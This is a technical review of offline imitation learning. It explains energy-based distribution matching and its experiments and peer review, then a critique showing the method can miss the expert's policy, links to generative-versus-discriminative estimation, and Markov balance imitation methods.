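Recordings show how often the expert reaches each state as well as what the expert does there. Behavioural cloning learns only the second of these, which Jarrett and colleagues regard as a waste of information. They set three requirements for an offline method:

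1. It learns the policy directly, without fitting a reward function first and without generic penalties that bias the result.
2. It takes account of the distribution of states as well as the choice of actions.
3. It needs only recordings. It doesn't solve a max-min game, and it doesn't rely on off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from recordings of another.

Behavioral cloning ignores the distribution of states. Offline versions of inverse reinforcement learning fit a reward function and must evaluate a new policy in every round. ValueDICE learns a policy directly, but through a max-min game with biased gradients.

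EDM starts from the KL divergence between visitation distributions, D_KL(d_E‖d_π). By the chain rule from the previous section, minimising it is the same as minimising

−E[log π_θ(a|s)] − E[log d_π(s)], with (s,a) drawn from d_E.

Both terms are averages over the expert's data, which is why EDM uses this direction of the divergence. The first is the cloning loss. The second depends on d_π(s), which can't be computed offline, so EDM replaces d_π(s) with a model p_θ(s).

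### A state model made from the policy's logits

A policy network for discrete actions outputs one number per action, the logit f_θ(s)[a], and turns the logits into probabilities:

π_θ(a|s) = exp f_θ(s)[a] / Σ_b exp f_θ(s)[b].

Adding the same constant to every logit in a state cancels out of this fraction. Cloning therefore leaves the overall level of the logits in each state undetermined, and EDM uses that level to represent how common the state is. It defines the energy of a state as

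U_θ(s) = −log Σ_a exp f_θ(s)[a]

and the state model as

p_θ(s) = exp(−U_θ(s)) / Z_θ,

where Z_θ is the total of exp(−U_θ(s)) over all states. States with low energy are common under the model. The idea comes from joint energy-based modelling, earlier work in which the logits of a classifier also define a distribution over its inputs.

Suppose a driver meets only green and amber lights, and a network gives these logits:

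| Light | Logit for carrying on | Logit for braking | Probability of braking | Sum of exponentials | Share of states under p_θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 8.39 | 0.69 |
| Amber | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 0.31 |

If 90% of the recorded lights are green, the state model underestimates the share of green lights. Adding 1.38 to both logits for green raises the modelled share to 0.90 and lowers the state loss from 0.448 to 0.325, while the probability of braking stays at 0.12.

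The full loss is

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a|s)] − E[log p_θ(s)] = −E[f_θ(s)[a]] + log Z_θ.

The second form follows because the sum over actions appears in both terms and cancels. Minimising the loss raises the logits of recorded state-action pairs relative to all other pairs, including pairs in states absent from the recordings.

When each state-action pair has its own logit, as in this example, the state term can fit any distribution without affecting the policy. In a neural network, the same weights produce the logits for every state, so fitting the state distribution can also change the policy. Jarrett and colleagues maintain that this adds no bias, but Swamy and colleagues dispute this with the counterexamples in the next section.

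### The training loop

Z_θ is a sum over every possible state, which is hopeless to compute when a state is an image or a patient's record. Its gradient is easier to estimate. Differentiating the state term gives

−∇E_{d_E}[log p_θ(s)] = E_{d_E}[∇U_θ(s)] − E_{p_θ}[∇U_θ(s)],

so a training step lowers the energy of recorded states and raises the energy of states drawn from the model. When the two sets of states have the same distribution, the terms cancel. This procedure is called contrastive divergence when the model's states come from a short, approximate sampling run.

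To draw states from the model, EDM uses Langevin sampling. One can picture the energy as the height of a landscape in which each state is a point. A sample starts somewhere and repeatedly moves a little way downhill, with some random noise:

s̃ ← s̃ − α ∂U_θ(s̃)/∂s̃ + σ × noise.

Persistent contrastive divergence keeps old samples in a buffer and continues from them, which is faster than starting from scratch each time. One round of training goes as follows.

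1. Draw 64 state-action pairs from the recordings.
2. Choose 64 starting points for the sampler. Each comes from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples with probability 0.95, and otherwise from a uniform distribution over states.
3. Move each point 20 Langevin steps, with α = 0.01 and σ = 0.01.
4. Compute the cloning loss on the recorded pairs. Add the average energy of the recorded states minus the average energy of the sampled ones.
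5. Return the samples to the buffer and update the weights.

In the experiments, training ran for 10,000 rounds. The loop does not interact with the environment, so it can produce impossible states, such as a combination of test results that no patient would have. It also samples only roughly from p_θ. Langevin steps of size 0.01 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14 to reproduce p_θ. The experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a setting carried over from the work on classifiers, so samples move mostly toward lower energy and tend to cluster in low-energy states more tightly than true samples from p_θ would.

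Jarrett and colleagues say EDM can handle discrete or continuous states, but this sampler needs a derivative with respect to the state, so discrete states would require a different sampler. The actions must be discrete.

### Results on control tasks

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In CartPole the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, in Acrobot it swings a jointed pendulum up to a given height, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. The fourth is the Atari game BeamRider, where the state is the screen image. The experts were programs that had learned each task by reinforcement learning.

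Jarrett and colleagues gave each method 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrations. They repeated every combination 50 times, using ten sets of demonstrations and five random initialisations of the network, and ran each learned policy for 300 test episodes. Besides cloning and ValueDICE, the baselines were an offline form of inverse reinforcement learning (DSFN) and a form of cloning that penalises the rewards implied by its logits (RCAL). The cloning baseline was EDM without the state term. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a random network scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

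| Task | Cloning, 1 demo | EDM, 1 demo | Cloning, 3 demos | EDM, 3 demos | Cloning, 15 demos | EDM, 15 demos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | 0.796 | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CartPole | 0.321 | 0.428 | 0.607 | 0.900 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| LunarLander | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| BeamRider | 0.124 | 0.486 | 0.147 | 0.790 | 0.401 | 0.991 |

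EDM had the highest average, or tied for it, in all 20 combinations of task and dataset size. Its gains over cloning were generally largest with few demonstrations. In CartPole, EDM kept the pole up for about 452 of 500 steps with three demonstrations, compared with about 311 for cloning, and the two performed equally well with 15. The exception was BeamRider, where cloning was still far behind with 15 demonstrations.

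The evidence for these gains is much stronger in some tasks than in others. If we treat the reported standard errors as independent, the CartPole gaps are clear for up to ten demonstrations, and with three demonstrations the gap is about five times its standard error. In Acrobot and LunarLander, the gap never exceeds one standard error. In BeamRider, the gap is large but always between one and two standard errors, because scores vary so much.

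The tests also measure reward, not agreement with the expert's action probabilities, and they use at most 15 demonstrations. They give evidence about small samples but don't show which policy EDM approaches as the number of demonstrations grows.

A smaller experiment isolates the state term better. EDM can learn from recordings that show states but not actions, which cloning cannot use. On CartPole, Jarrett and colleagues gave EDM one full demonstration plus state-only data, up to seven times the original amount. Its score improved by about as much as its initial lead over ValueDICE (0.428 to 0.324). Three full demonstrations helped far more. But the extra states enter training only through the state term, so that term evidently helped somewhat here.

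### Results on hospital records

The medical data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. Jarrett and colleagues used the records of 5,833 patients who had received antibiotics or mechanical ventilation, with one step per day for up to 20 days. The state was 28 vital signs and laboratory results from each of the past two days. In one version of the task the learner predicted whether the doctors would ventilate the patient, and in the other it chose among ventilation, antibiotics, both and neither. They split the data ten times, each time holding out a fifth of the patients for testing.

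| Method | Accuracy, two actions | Accuracy, four actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 0.861 | 0.696 |
| RCAL | 0.872 | 0.701 |
| DSFN | 0.865 | 0.682 |
| ValueDICE | 0.875 | 0.707 |
| EDM | 0.891 | 0.720 |

With four actions, EDM agreed with the doctors on 72.0% of days, compared with 69.6% for cloning. Agreement is a reasonable measure when nobody can try the policies on patients, but it cannot show whether EDM handles the consequences of its own actions better, because the doctors' decisions led to every test state. On such states, a policy with the doctors' exact probabilities would have the best expected accuracy, and cloning converges to that policy if the policy class contains it. EDM's lead must therefore come from cloning's errors with limited data, from misspecification or from imperfect training.

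### What the reviewers found

Jarrett and colleagues originally made a stronger claim about the state model. In the version they submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, a lemma stated that p_θ(s) was the policy's true state visitation distribution. One of the paper's four reviewers objected that the true distribution depends on the environment's dynamics, while the model depends only on the policy's parameters. The driver above has the same logits in a town where 10% of lights are amber as in one where 30% are, so p_θ is the same in both towns and cannot match the true distribution in both.

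The lemma's proof multiplies π_θ(a|s) by d_π(s) and writes the product as exp f_θ(s)[a]/Z_θ. This step is valid only if d_π(s) is proportional to Σ_a exp f_θ(s)[a], which is what the lemma was supposed to prove.

In their reply, Jarrett and colleagues withdrew the lemma and conceded that p_θ is only an approximation and that nobody can obtain the true distribution without running the policy. The published paper therefore gives a different reason to expect an improvement: the policy and state model share parameters, as in multitask learning, and the model is smoother than a handful of recorded states, which should help most when demonstrations are scarce. The reviewer had also asked for intuition or analysis of how good the approximation is, but the paper gives no bound on its error.

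The same reviewer questioned a step that moved a gradient inside an average over p_θ, even though p_θ changes with θ. The reviewer's counterexample was a variable x that equals 0 with probability θ and 1 otherwise. The average of θx is θ(1 − θ), whose slope at θ = 0.3 is 0.4, but moving the gradient inside gives 0.7. Jarrett and colleagues answered with a lemma that permits the exchange under smoothness conditions, and the reviewer accepted it. But the lemma covers only distributions that do not depend on θ, so the objection was correct. The objection does not affect the algorithm, which holds the sampled states fixed when it computes the gradient. This is standard contrastive divergence, as Jarrett and colleagues note in the paper's appendix.

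The reviewer's remaining complaint was about the cloning baseline. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units can badly overfit a few demonstrations, and the reviewer expected a simpler policy class, such as a linear one, to do well on these tasks. Overfitting is plausible because 10,000 rounds of 64 pairs go through a 500-step CartPole demonstration about 1,280 times. Li and colleagues' later success with weight decay on other simulated robots also suggests overfitting.

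Jarrett and colleagues replied that imitation papers conventionally use one architecture for every method, but they also added a linear cloning baseline and plotted it for LunarLander. The reviewer raised the paper's score by one point but kept the complaint, arguing that practitioners can choose another architecture. Jarrett and colleagues left the linear baseline out of the published results table and wrote in the appendix that linear classifiers would not be a fair comparison.

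The meta-reviewer recommended accepting Jarrett and colleagues' paper on condition that they correct the lemma and remove any misleading claims associated with it. The meta-reviewer also strongly recommended adding a simple and probably very strong baseline, which would learn a transition model from the recordings and then match visitation distributions inside that model. The published comparison does not include this baseline, so the experiments do not compare EDM with an offline method that estimates the dynamics and uses them to predict which states a policy will visit.

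### Later use

In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which came from the same laboratory as EDM, Chan and van der Schaar called EDM the state of the art in offline imitation and used it as a baseline on three of the same control tasks and on MIMIC-III. They note that every method they compared can reach the expert's level on the control tasks with enough demonstrations, so they tested only small datasets. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also compares a new method with EDM, but it takes the baseline scores from Chan and van der Schaar, so it doesn't independently check them.

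Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, extends EDM to experts with different goals. The extension sorts demonstrations into groups and trains an EDM policy for each group. With 53 demonstrations from students using a probability tutor, it predicted students' choices, such as whether to solve the next problem or see a worked example, better than ordinary EDM and behavioral cloning did.

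Islam also reports a classroom trial in which students made these choices themselves and an EDM policy overrode them only when its choice differed. These students learned more than students who received the same kinds of problem without adaptive guidance. Their test scores, adjusted for prior knowledge, were also higher than those of students with a reinforcement learning policy trained on far more data, and the EDM policy overrode students less than half as often. The trial had no group with a cloned policy, so its results don't show how much the state term contributed and how much came from imitating good students.

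## Why energy-based distribution matching can miss the expert with unlimited data

Swamy and colleagues, whose critique supplied the two-state example, make two arguments against energy-based distribution matching (EDM). First, the state model p_θ(s) need not resemble the states the policy visits. Second, sharing parameters between the policy and the state model can move the policy away from the expert's, even with unlimited demonstrations. Both arguments are right, but only the second bears on consistency. Its published proof has a gap that is easy to fill.

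### Changing the state model without changing the policy

As in the traffic-light example, adding some amount g(s) to every logit in state s changes the state model but not the policy, and so not the real visitation distribution d_π either. The new state model is

p_θ(s) ∝ e^g(s) Σ_a exp f_θ(s)[a]

In the two-state example, take the logit of a1 to be 0 in both states, and the logit of a2 to be θ in s1 and θ/2 in s2. At the expert's θ = 1, the exponentials of the logits add up to 3.72 in s1 and 2.65 in s2, so the model gives s2 a share of 2.65/6.37, or 0.416. Adding 1 to both logits in s2 raises that share to 0.66 but doesn't change the policy or the real share q.

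Swamy and colleagues also choose g(s) = −log Σ_a exp f_θ(s)[a], which makes the model uniform over states regardless of the policy. Their formula for the energy here omits the minus sign in Jarrett and colleagues' definition. As written, this would make states with large logits rare instead of common. The error doesn't affect the result, because this g(s) gives a uniform model under either sign, and their later gradient calculation uses the correct sign.

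A reviewer of the EDM paper had already raised the same objection, and Jarrett and colleagues had accepted it. Swamy and colleagues thank them for responding to the critique with a blog post that recognises the notational issue, but don't mention any concession about shared parameters.

A wrong state model does not by itself make EDM inconsistent, because a loss can contain a poor model of the states and still have its minimum at the expert's policy. But the argument does undermine Jarrett and colleagues' explanation of why EDM should work, which is that the state term restricts the learner to policies whose state visits match the recordings. In the two-state example, every policy visits s2 equally often, so that restriction would exclude nothing, and a term that used the real d_π(s) would not affect which policy is learned.

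The paper's more technical defence has the same problem. Jarrett and colleagues treat the logits as long-run values Q(s,a) and define V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). Behavioural cloning then maximises the average of Q(s,a) minus the average of V(s), both taken over the expert's states. They argue that EDM corrects this objective by averaging V over the states the learner's own policy visits, but EDM actually averages it over states drawn from p_θ. If EDM used the learner's real states in the two-state example, its objective would be identical to cloning's, because the learner visits each state as often as the expert does.

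### The gradient at the expert's policy

Suppose training starts at θ = 1, where the learner already has the expert's policy. The cloning term has zero gradient there. Swamy and colleagues calculate that log p_θ(s2) has a slope of −0.245 and conclude that the gradient of the whole loss is nonzero.

The loss, however, averages over both states, and log p_θ(s1) has a slope of +0.175. The two can cancel. Averaged over the expert's visits, the slope is

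(1 − q) × 0.175 − q × 0.245 = 0.420 × (0.416 − q),

which is zero when q = 0.416. That number is also the share the model itself gives to s2 at θ = 1, because the two halves of the state term's gradient cancel when recorded and modelled states have the same distribution.

As written, the proof works only for an expert that spends all its time in s2. The theorem is still true, because it requires only that some environment and some expert in the policy class give a nonzero gradient. In this family, every value of q except 0.416 gives one. That exception also depends on the expert, and for θ = 2 it is q = 0.307 instead. Consistency requires convergence for every expert in the class, so no value of q makes EDM consistent here.

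The critique also considers a learner that starts at θ = 0, where log p_θ(s2) has a slope of −0.125, pointing away from the expert. Averaging over both states changes this slope too, to 0.25 × (0.5 − q), where q is the fraction of time the expert spends in s2. If q is below 0.5, the state term initially pushes the learner towards the expert. If q is between 0.5 and 0.848, the state term pushes the learner away from the expert, but the cloning term outweighs it. The full gradient at θ = 0 points away from the expert only if q is above 0.848.

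### Where the loss has its minimum

Gradients at one or two points don't show where training ends up. For that we need the whole population loss, which in this example is

L(θ) = log(2 + e^θ + e^(θ/2)) − θ[0.731(1 − q) + 0.311q].

The logarithm is log Z_θ, and the rest is the average logit of the expert's actions. The loss is convex, so it has a single minimum, and EDM converges to that minimum as the number of recordings grows.

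| Real share of s2 (q) | Limit of θ | Probability of a2 in s1 | Probability of a2 in s2 | Modelled share of s2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.416 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | −0.13 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The expert chooses a2 with probability 0.73 in s1 and 0.62 in s2. With q = 0.9, the learner ends up giving a1 a slightly higher probability than a2 in both states. Its average squared Hellinger distance from the expert tends to 0.025 instead of zero.

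This happens because θ controls both how strongly the policy prefers a2 and the modelled share of each state. A large θ makes the exponentials in s1 add up to much more than those in s2, so a strong preference for a2 in s1 also means a large modelled share for s1. When the expert is mostly in s2, minimizing the loss can improve the state model only by weakening that preference. Even then the improvement is small, because no value of θ gives s2 a share above 0.547.

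Starting from the expert's policy with q = 0.9, training changes the loss as follows.

| Part of the loss | At θ = 1 (the expert) | At θ = −0.13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning term | 0.655 | 0.704 |
| State term | 0.843 | 0.681 |
| Total | 1.498 | 1.385 |

The total loss falls by 0.113 while the policy gets worse. It would fall by the same amount on held-out recordings, as with the fixed weight-decay penalty. A developer who monitored the cloning term separately would at least see that term rise.

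The limit also depends on how the programmer writes the logits, even when the expert and environment stay the same. Suppose the logits in s1 are −θ/2 and θ/2 instead of 0 and θ, and those in s2 are −θ/4 and θ/4 instead of 0 and θ/2. Every θ still gives the same policy, and cloning returns the same estimate from the same recordings. But EDM's limits for q = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 change from 1.78, 0.81 and −0.13 to 1.50, 0.97 and 0.51.

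### Joint and conditional likelihood

Statisticians were studying this kind of failure long before EDM. The EDM loss is the expected value of −log p_θ(s,a), so minimising it fits a joint model of states and actions by maximum likelihood, which statisticians call generative fitting. Cloning uses maximum likelihood to fit only the distribution of actions given states, which they call discriminative fitting.

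With unlimited data, joint fitting picks the θ whose joint distribution p_θ(s,a) is closest in KL divergence to the expert's d_E(s,a). This divergence is the sum of a part for states and a part for actions. The policy class contains the expert's policy at θ = 1, which makes the action part zero. But unless q = 0.416, no θ makes both parts zero, so the joint model is misspecified even though the policy class is not. EDM then fits the states better than θ = 1 would but the actions worse, although a learner that only has to act doesn't need the state model.

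*An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators* (Liang and Jordan, 2008) compares joint and conditional fitting for a broad family of models that includes the two-state one. It evaluates each by its expected log loss in predicting an output from an input, here an action from a state. If the joint model is correct, both estimators converge to the truth, and with a large sample the joint estimator's error is no larger than the conditional estimator's. In the paper's smallest example, with one binary input and one binary output, the expected excess log loss is about 0.75/n for joint fitting and 1/n for conditional fitting.

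If the joint model is wrong, the ranking reverses, and conditional fitting does better in the limit. Conditional fitting converges to the best predictor in the family, and its log loss approaches that predictor's at a rate of 1/n. Joint fitting generally converges to a worse predictor, and its log loss approaches that predictor's at the slower rate of 1/√n. Liang and Jordan note that the reversal appears sudden partly because the comparison considers only the limit. When the joint model is very slightly wrong, they expect joint fitting to remain ahead at moderate sample sizes.

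Liang and Jordan also tested the theory on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. With 38,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, joint fitting labelled 93.5% of test words correctly and conditional fitting 95.6%. The theory predicts this order because the joint model was a crude description of how people write. They then generated artificial sentences from the fitted joint model, which made the model correct by construction. On these sentences, joint fitting was more accurate, at 89.8% against 87.9%. However, the artificial training set had only 1,000 sentences, so some of the reversal may come from having less data.

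### Lower variance in small samples

Joint fitting can be more accurate on small samples because it estimates the parameters from the inputs as well as the outputs. In the two-state example, the EDM estimate of θ depends partly on the number of visits to s2, whereas the cloning estimate depends only on what the expert did on each visit. At q = 0.416, where the joint model happens to be correct, the standard error of θ from 10,000 recorded pairs is 0.023 under EDM and 0.027 under cloning. Cloning would need about 31% more pairs to be as precise.

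At q = 0.5, EDM still varies less than cloning but converges to 0.81 instead of 1. The next table gives the root-mean-square error in θ, which combines both kinds of error. It uses the standard large-sample approximation, which is rough for the first row.

| Recorded pairs | Cloning | EDM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 75 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.19 |

EDM is better with fewer than about 75 pairs and worse with more. At q = 0.9, the same calculation gives a crossover at about eight pairs, which is too few for the approximation to be reliable, so EDM has little or no useful advantage there.

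Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found a similar crossover between two standard classifiers. Logistic regression, which is conditional, had the lower error with unlimited data, but naive Bayes, which is joint, could approach its own, higher limiting error with far fewer examples. In an experiment with 11 variables, *Learning Mixed Graphical Models* (2012) reports that the conditional model beat the joint one at every sample size except the smallest, 100. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, got their best results from a balance of the joint and conditional approaches when labelled examples were scarce.

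EDM's lead over cloning partly fits this pattern, since it shrank with more demonstrations in every control task except BeamRider. Lower variance or ordinary regularisation could explain the lead without any contribution from the environment's dynamics.

Recordings of states without actions provide extra information about the policy if the joint model is correct. But if the model is wrong and each extra state counts as one more observation, they give the state term more weight. In the two-state example with q = 0.9, as state-only recordings increasingly outnumber state-action pairs, the estimate moves past −0.13 towards −1.76, the value at which the model's share for s2 is highest. At that value, the learner chooses a2 in s1 only 15% of the time, compared with the expert's 73%.

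### Does spare freedom in the logits prevent bias?

Jarrett and colleagues anticipated the charge of bias. In their view, the state term "does *not* add any bias" because it uses only a degree of freedom that cloning does not use, the overall level of the logits in each state. One could fairly say that the two-state example removes this freedom by fixing the logit of a1 at 0.

Restoring the freedom solves the problem in that example. Adding a parameter b to both logits in s2 lets the model give s2 any share without changing θ, so the minimum is at θ = 1 for every q. With q = 0.9, b is 2.54 at the minimum.

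The same reasoning works for any finite set of states if the class can add an arbitrary g(s) to the logits. For any policy, the learner can adjust g(s) until the state model fits the recordings perfectly. The lowest achievable state loss is therefore the same for every policy, so only the cloning term affects which policy minimises the total loss. This proves that there is no bias, but it also means that exact minimisation with an unrestricted g(s) gives EDM no advantage over cloning. The argument applies to any finite set of recordings as well as to the population, so the exact minimisers of the EDM loss and the cloning loss have the same policy. Any gain from EDM has to come from limits on g(s) or from training that stops short of the minimum.

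Giving each action its own output, as ordinary policy networks do, doesn't guarantee enough freedom. Suppose a car's position in its lane is x = −1 (left of centre), 0 (centre) or 1 (right of centre). Whatever the driver does, the car spends half its time in the centre and a quarter on each side. The expert steers back towards the centre with probability 0.88 from either side, and steers left or right with equal probability in the centre. The learner gives each steering action a logit of the form wx + c, with separate values of w and c for each action. The policies it can represent include the expert's.

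The learner can add the same straight line in x to both logits without changing its policy. This can shift the state model's weight between left and right, but it can't raise the centre relative to both sides. At the expert's policy, the best available state model therefore puts the car in the centre only 24% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Weakening the steering raises the centre's share, so even with unlimited data, EDM learns to steer back towards the centre with probability 0.77 instead of the expert's 0.88. The modelled share of the centre still rises to only 30%. If each logit also had a term in x², the learner could add any function of the three positions to both logits and would recover the expert.

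A large neural network is probably closer to the case with full freedom, because it can approximate many functions g(s). The bias may then be small, but nobody has established how small it is in the networks Jarrett and colleagues used, since the critique has no experiments and the EDM experiments did not measure it. The published EDM paper also gives shared weights as the reason to expect an improvement. But weights that carry information from the states into the policy can also carry the state model's errors, which makes this reason hard to reconcile with the claim of no bias.

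### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to give the state model its own parameters ψ. The loss becomes

−E[log π_θ(a|s)] − E[log p_ψ(s)],

and θ appears only in the first term. The policy is then exactly what cloning would have produced, so the state model costs computation and contributes nothing.

Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, and later Bishop and Lasserre (2007) offer a way to keep some of the benefit. They treat conditional fitting of a joint model as fitting a different model, and Bishop and Lasserre describe joint and conditional fitting as two choices of prior over the parameters. In a model with parameters θ for the actions and ψ for the states, a prior that forces θ = ψ gives joint fitting, and one that treats them as independent gives conditional fitting. A prior that only favours similar values gives something in between.

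The in-between prior's total influence stays fixed while the evidence from the recordings grows with n, so its weight in the average loss shrinks like 1/n. The states can still steady the policy estimate when there are few demonstrations, but as n grows the recorded actions determine θ, and the learner is consistent under the usual conditions. EDM's error remains because a prior that forces equality does not weaken with more data.

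A cruder way to get the same effect is to keep one set of parameters but multiply the state term by a weight w_n that shrinks to zero as n grows. With q = 0.9, the estimate converges to −0.13 if the weight is fixed at 1, to 0.76 if it is fixed at 0.1, and to 0.97 if it is fixed at 0.01. Any schedule that takes the weight to zero makes the two-state learner consistent, much as it did for weight decay. To keep the bias from dominating in large samples, the weight should shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. At 10,000 pairs that means a weight of 0.01, which shifts the estimate by about 0.028, less than cloning's standard error of 0.037 at this q. EDM as published gives the two terms equal weight at every sample size.

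Another option is to train different parameters on different objectives. *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models* (Raina, Shen and colleagues, 2003) fits most of a classifier's parameters by joint likelihood and the few remaining ones by conditional likelihood. An imitation learner could likewise fit a network's early layers to states and actions together, then train the final layer on log loss alone. This is consistent only if the final layer can express the expert's policy using the features the early layers learn.

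All these repairs weaken the link between the policy and the state model, which gives up some of EDM's potential advantage in small samples. It is hard to decide from state data alone how much to weaken the link. In the two-state example, q = 0.5 looks close to the modelled share of 0.416, yet the bias outweighs the gain in precision after 75 steps. Held-out log loss on the actions is a better guide, because the expert's policy minimises it in the limit.

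### Checking the gradient at a known expert

Swamy and colleagues' calculation suggests a test that a developer can run on any offline imitation loss before trusting it. The developer chooses weights θ_E for the policy network, uses that network as the expert, records its behavior in a simulator, and computes the gradient of each term of the loss at θ_E. Because the expert is in the policy class by construction, policy misspecification can't explain the results.

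With 10,000 recorded pairs from the two-state example at q = 0.9, the gradient of the cloning term is typically within about 0.003 of zero, and more recordings bring it closer. The gradient of the state term stays at about 0.203 regardless of the number of recordings. Comparing the gradients at two sample sizes is therefore more informative than measuring them at one.

A nonzero gradient at the expert's policy does not always mean that training will end at a different policy. In a lookup table, the logits can have the right differences between actions but the wrong overall levels. The EDM gradient is then nonzero, and the first few updates may change the policy, but the minimum that training approaches still has the expert's action probabilities. In the two-state example, any change in θ changes the policy, so training cannot lower the loss without moving away from the expert's policy. For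 a network with many weights, one can check by continuing training from θ_E until the loss settles and then measuring how far the action probabilities have moved in the states the expert visits.

A zero gradient can also be misleading. At q = 0.416, EDM passes the test for the expert with θ = 1 but would fail it for almost any other expert. Repeating the test with several experts, and with environments where the expert visits the states in different proportions, makes it unlikely that EDM passes every time by coincidence.

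The test environment should also be small enough to compute Z_θ exactly. EDM's sampler only approximates p_θ, so a gradient estimated from its samples mixes sampling errors with errors in the loss. More demonstrations won't remove either kind of error, and a better sampler can fix only the sampling errors.

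## Other offline methods that add a fitted distribution to the loss

EDM does not recover the expert's policy in the two-state example because one parameter controls both the policy and the state model. Three other offline methods also use an extra distribution in training, and in most of them it has its own parameters. As with EDM, we assume unlimited demonstrations, exact minimisation and a policy class that contains the expert's policy, and ask whether that policy minimises the loss.

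### Markov balance imitation

Suppose the expert takes action a in state s. The probability that the next state is s′ and the expert's next action is a′ is

P(s′,a′|s,a) = π_E(a′|s′) T(s′|s,a),

where T is the transition probability. Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, call this the Markov balance equation and build a loss from it. They first fit a model P̂ of the left-hand side and a separate model T̂ of the transitions. Both are normalizing flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its density computable. They then hold the two models fixed and train the policy to minimise

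α E[(log P̂(s′,a′|s,a) − log π_θ(a′|s′) − log T̂(s′|s,a))²] + β × (cloning loss),

where the average runs over recorded transitions.

If both models are exact, log T cancels, and the bracket becomes log π_E(a′|s′) − log π_θ(a′|s′). The penalty is then zero at the expert's policy and nowhere else, because a policy with zero penalty must match the probability of every action the expert takes, and those probabilities already add up to 1. The cloning loss is also minimized at the expert's policy, so the sum has its minimum there.

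The cancellation also removes the dynamics from the loss. With exact models, the penalty compares actions in recorded states, as cloning does, and does not account for where the learner's own mistakes would lead. Unlike ValueDICE, the method needs neither a max-min game nor the assumption that episodes never end, since every recorded transition, including the last, satisfies the balance equation.

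### Errors in the two fitted densities

An error in P̂ directly causes an error in the policy. Suppose a driver brakes at 70% of amber lights, T̂ is exact, and P̂ implies a braking rate of 60%. The penalty alone is minimized at 60%. Adding log loss with equal weight moves the minimum to about 64%, and with α = 0.001 and β = 1 the minimum is at 69.98%.

An error in T̂ works differently because T̂ doesn't depend on a′. If T̂ is wrong by the same factor for every route into s′, and c = log(T/T̂), the average penalty in s′ is

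c² + 2c D_KL(π_E‖π_θ) + E[(log π_E − log π_θ)²].

When T̂ is too small, c is positive and the minimum stays at the expert, although the penalty there is no longer zero. When T̂ is too large, the middle term rewards distance from the expert. For the same driver, the minimum stays at 0.70 when T̂ is too large by a factor of two, but moves to 0.24 when it is too large by a factor of four. T̂ must sum to 1, so it can be too large only in some states. A small α also helps, because log loss then easily outweighs the middle term.

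Even with correct counts, the penalty can be misleading in small samples. With lookup tables, P̂/T̂ is the fraction of visits to s′ from one particular pair (s,a) in which the expert took a given action, whereas cloning pools all visits to s′. If ten amber lights follow ten different pairs, and the driver brakes at seven of them, P̂/T̂ equals 1 on every recorded transition. The penalty alone then chooses a braking rate of 0.59, compared with 0.7 for cloning.

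Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier version of the method in *Conditional Kernel Imitation Learning for Continuous State Environments*. It estimates each of the two densities by averaging smooth bumps centred on the recordings. They proved that these estimates are consistent, but did not prove it for the policy. The theorem assumes independent transitions with a smooth joint density. A task like CartPole has no such density, because its next state follows exactly from the current state and action. The loss also includes an entropy bonus, which changes the limiting policy if its weight stays fixed, as in GAIL.

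The 2024 version adds Gaussian noise when fitting the flows, to stabilise training on small datasets. If the noise doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, the flows converge to blurred densities, and the penalty favours a blurred policy.

### Results and later versions

In the 2024 experiments, Markov balance imitation reached near-expert performance in CartPole with one demonstration, and in Acrobot and LunarLander with at most three. It generally beat cloning, EDM and ValueDICE when data were scarce. With one demonstration it also came close to the expert on several simulated robots. On Walker2d, Agrawal and colleagues found that the penalty alone and the cloning loss alone did about equally well. Only the combination that used the penalty as a mild regulariser on the cloning loss (α = 0.001, β = 1) came close to the expert.

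*Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a balance equation to train policies for changed dynamics, such as those of a robot whose joints wear out. The learner minimises the cloning loss under the worst state distribution the expert could produce if the transition probabilities changed by a limited amount.

As before, under realizability the expert still minimizes the loss after the states are reweighted, and it remains the only minimizer because the allowed reweightings include the original state distribution. The balance equation ensures that the reweighted data keep the expert's action probabilities, which matters when the loss uses recorded actions.

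Since the limit is the same as cloning's, any benefit has to come from limited data or misspecification. The bound on the shift in the expert's visits can also be very loose. If each transition distribution may shift by ρ′ in total variation, the bound is ρ′/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ′ = 0.01, it equals 1 and excludes nothing.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) applies a similar worst-case loss to a family of policies indexed by a latent variable z. The learner chooses only z, so realizability holds only if some z gives the expert's policy.

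### Diffusion-augmented cloning

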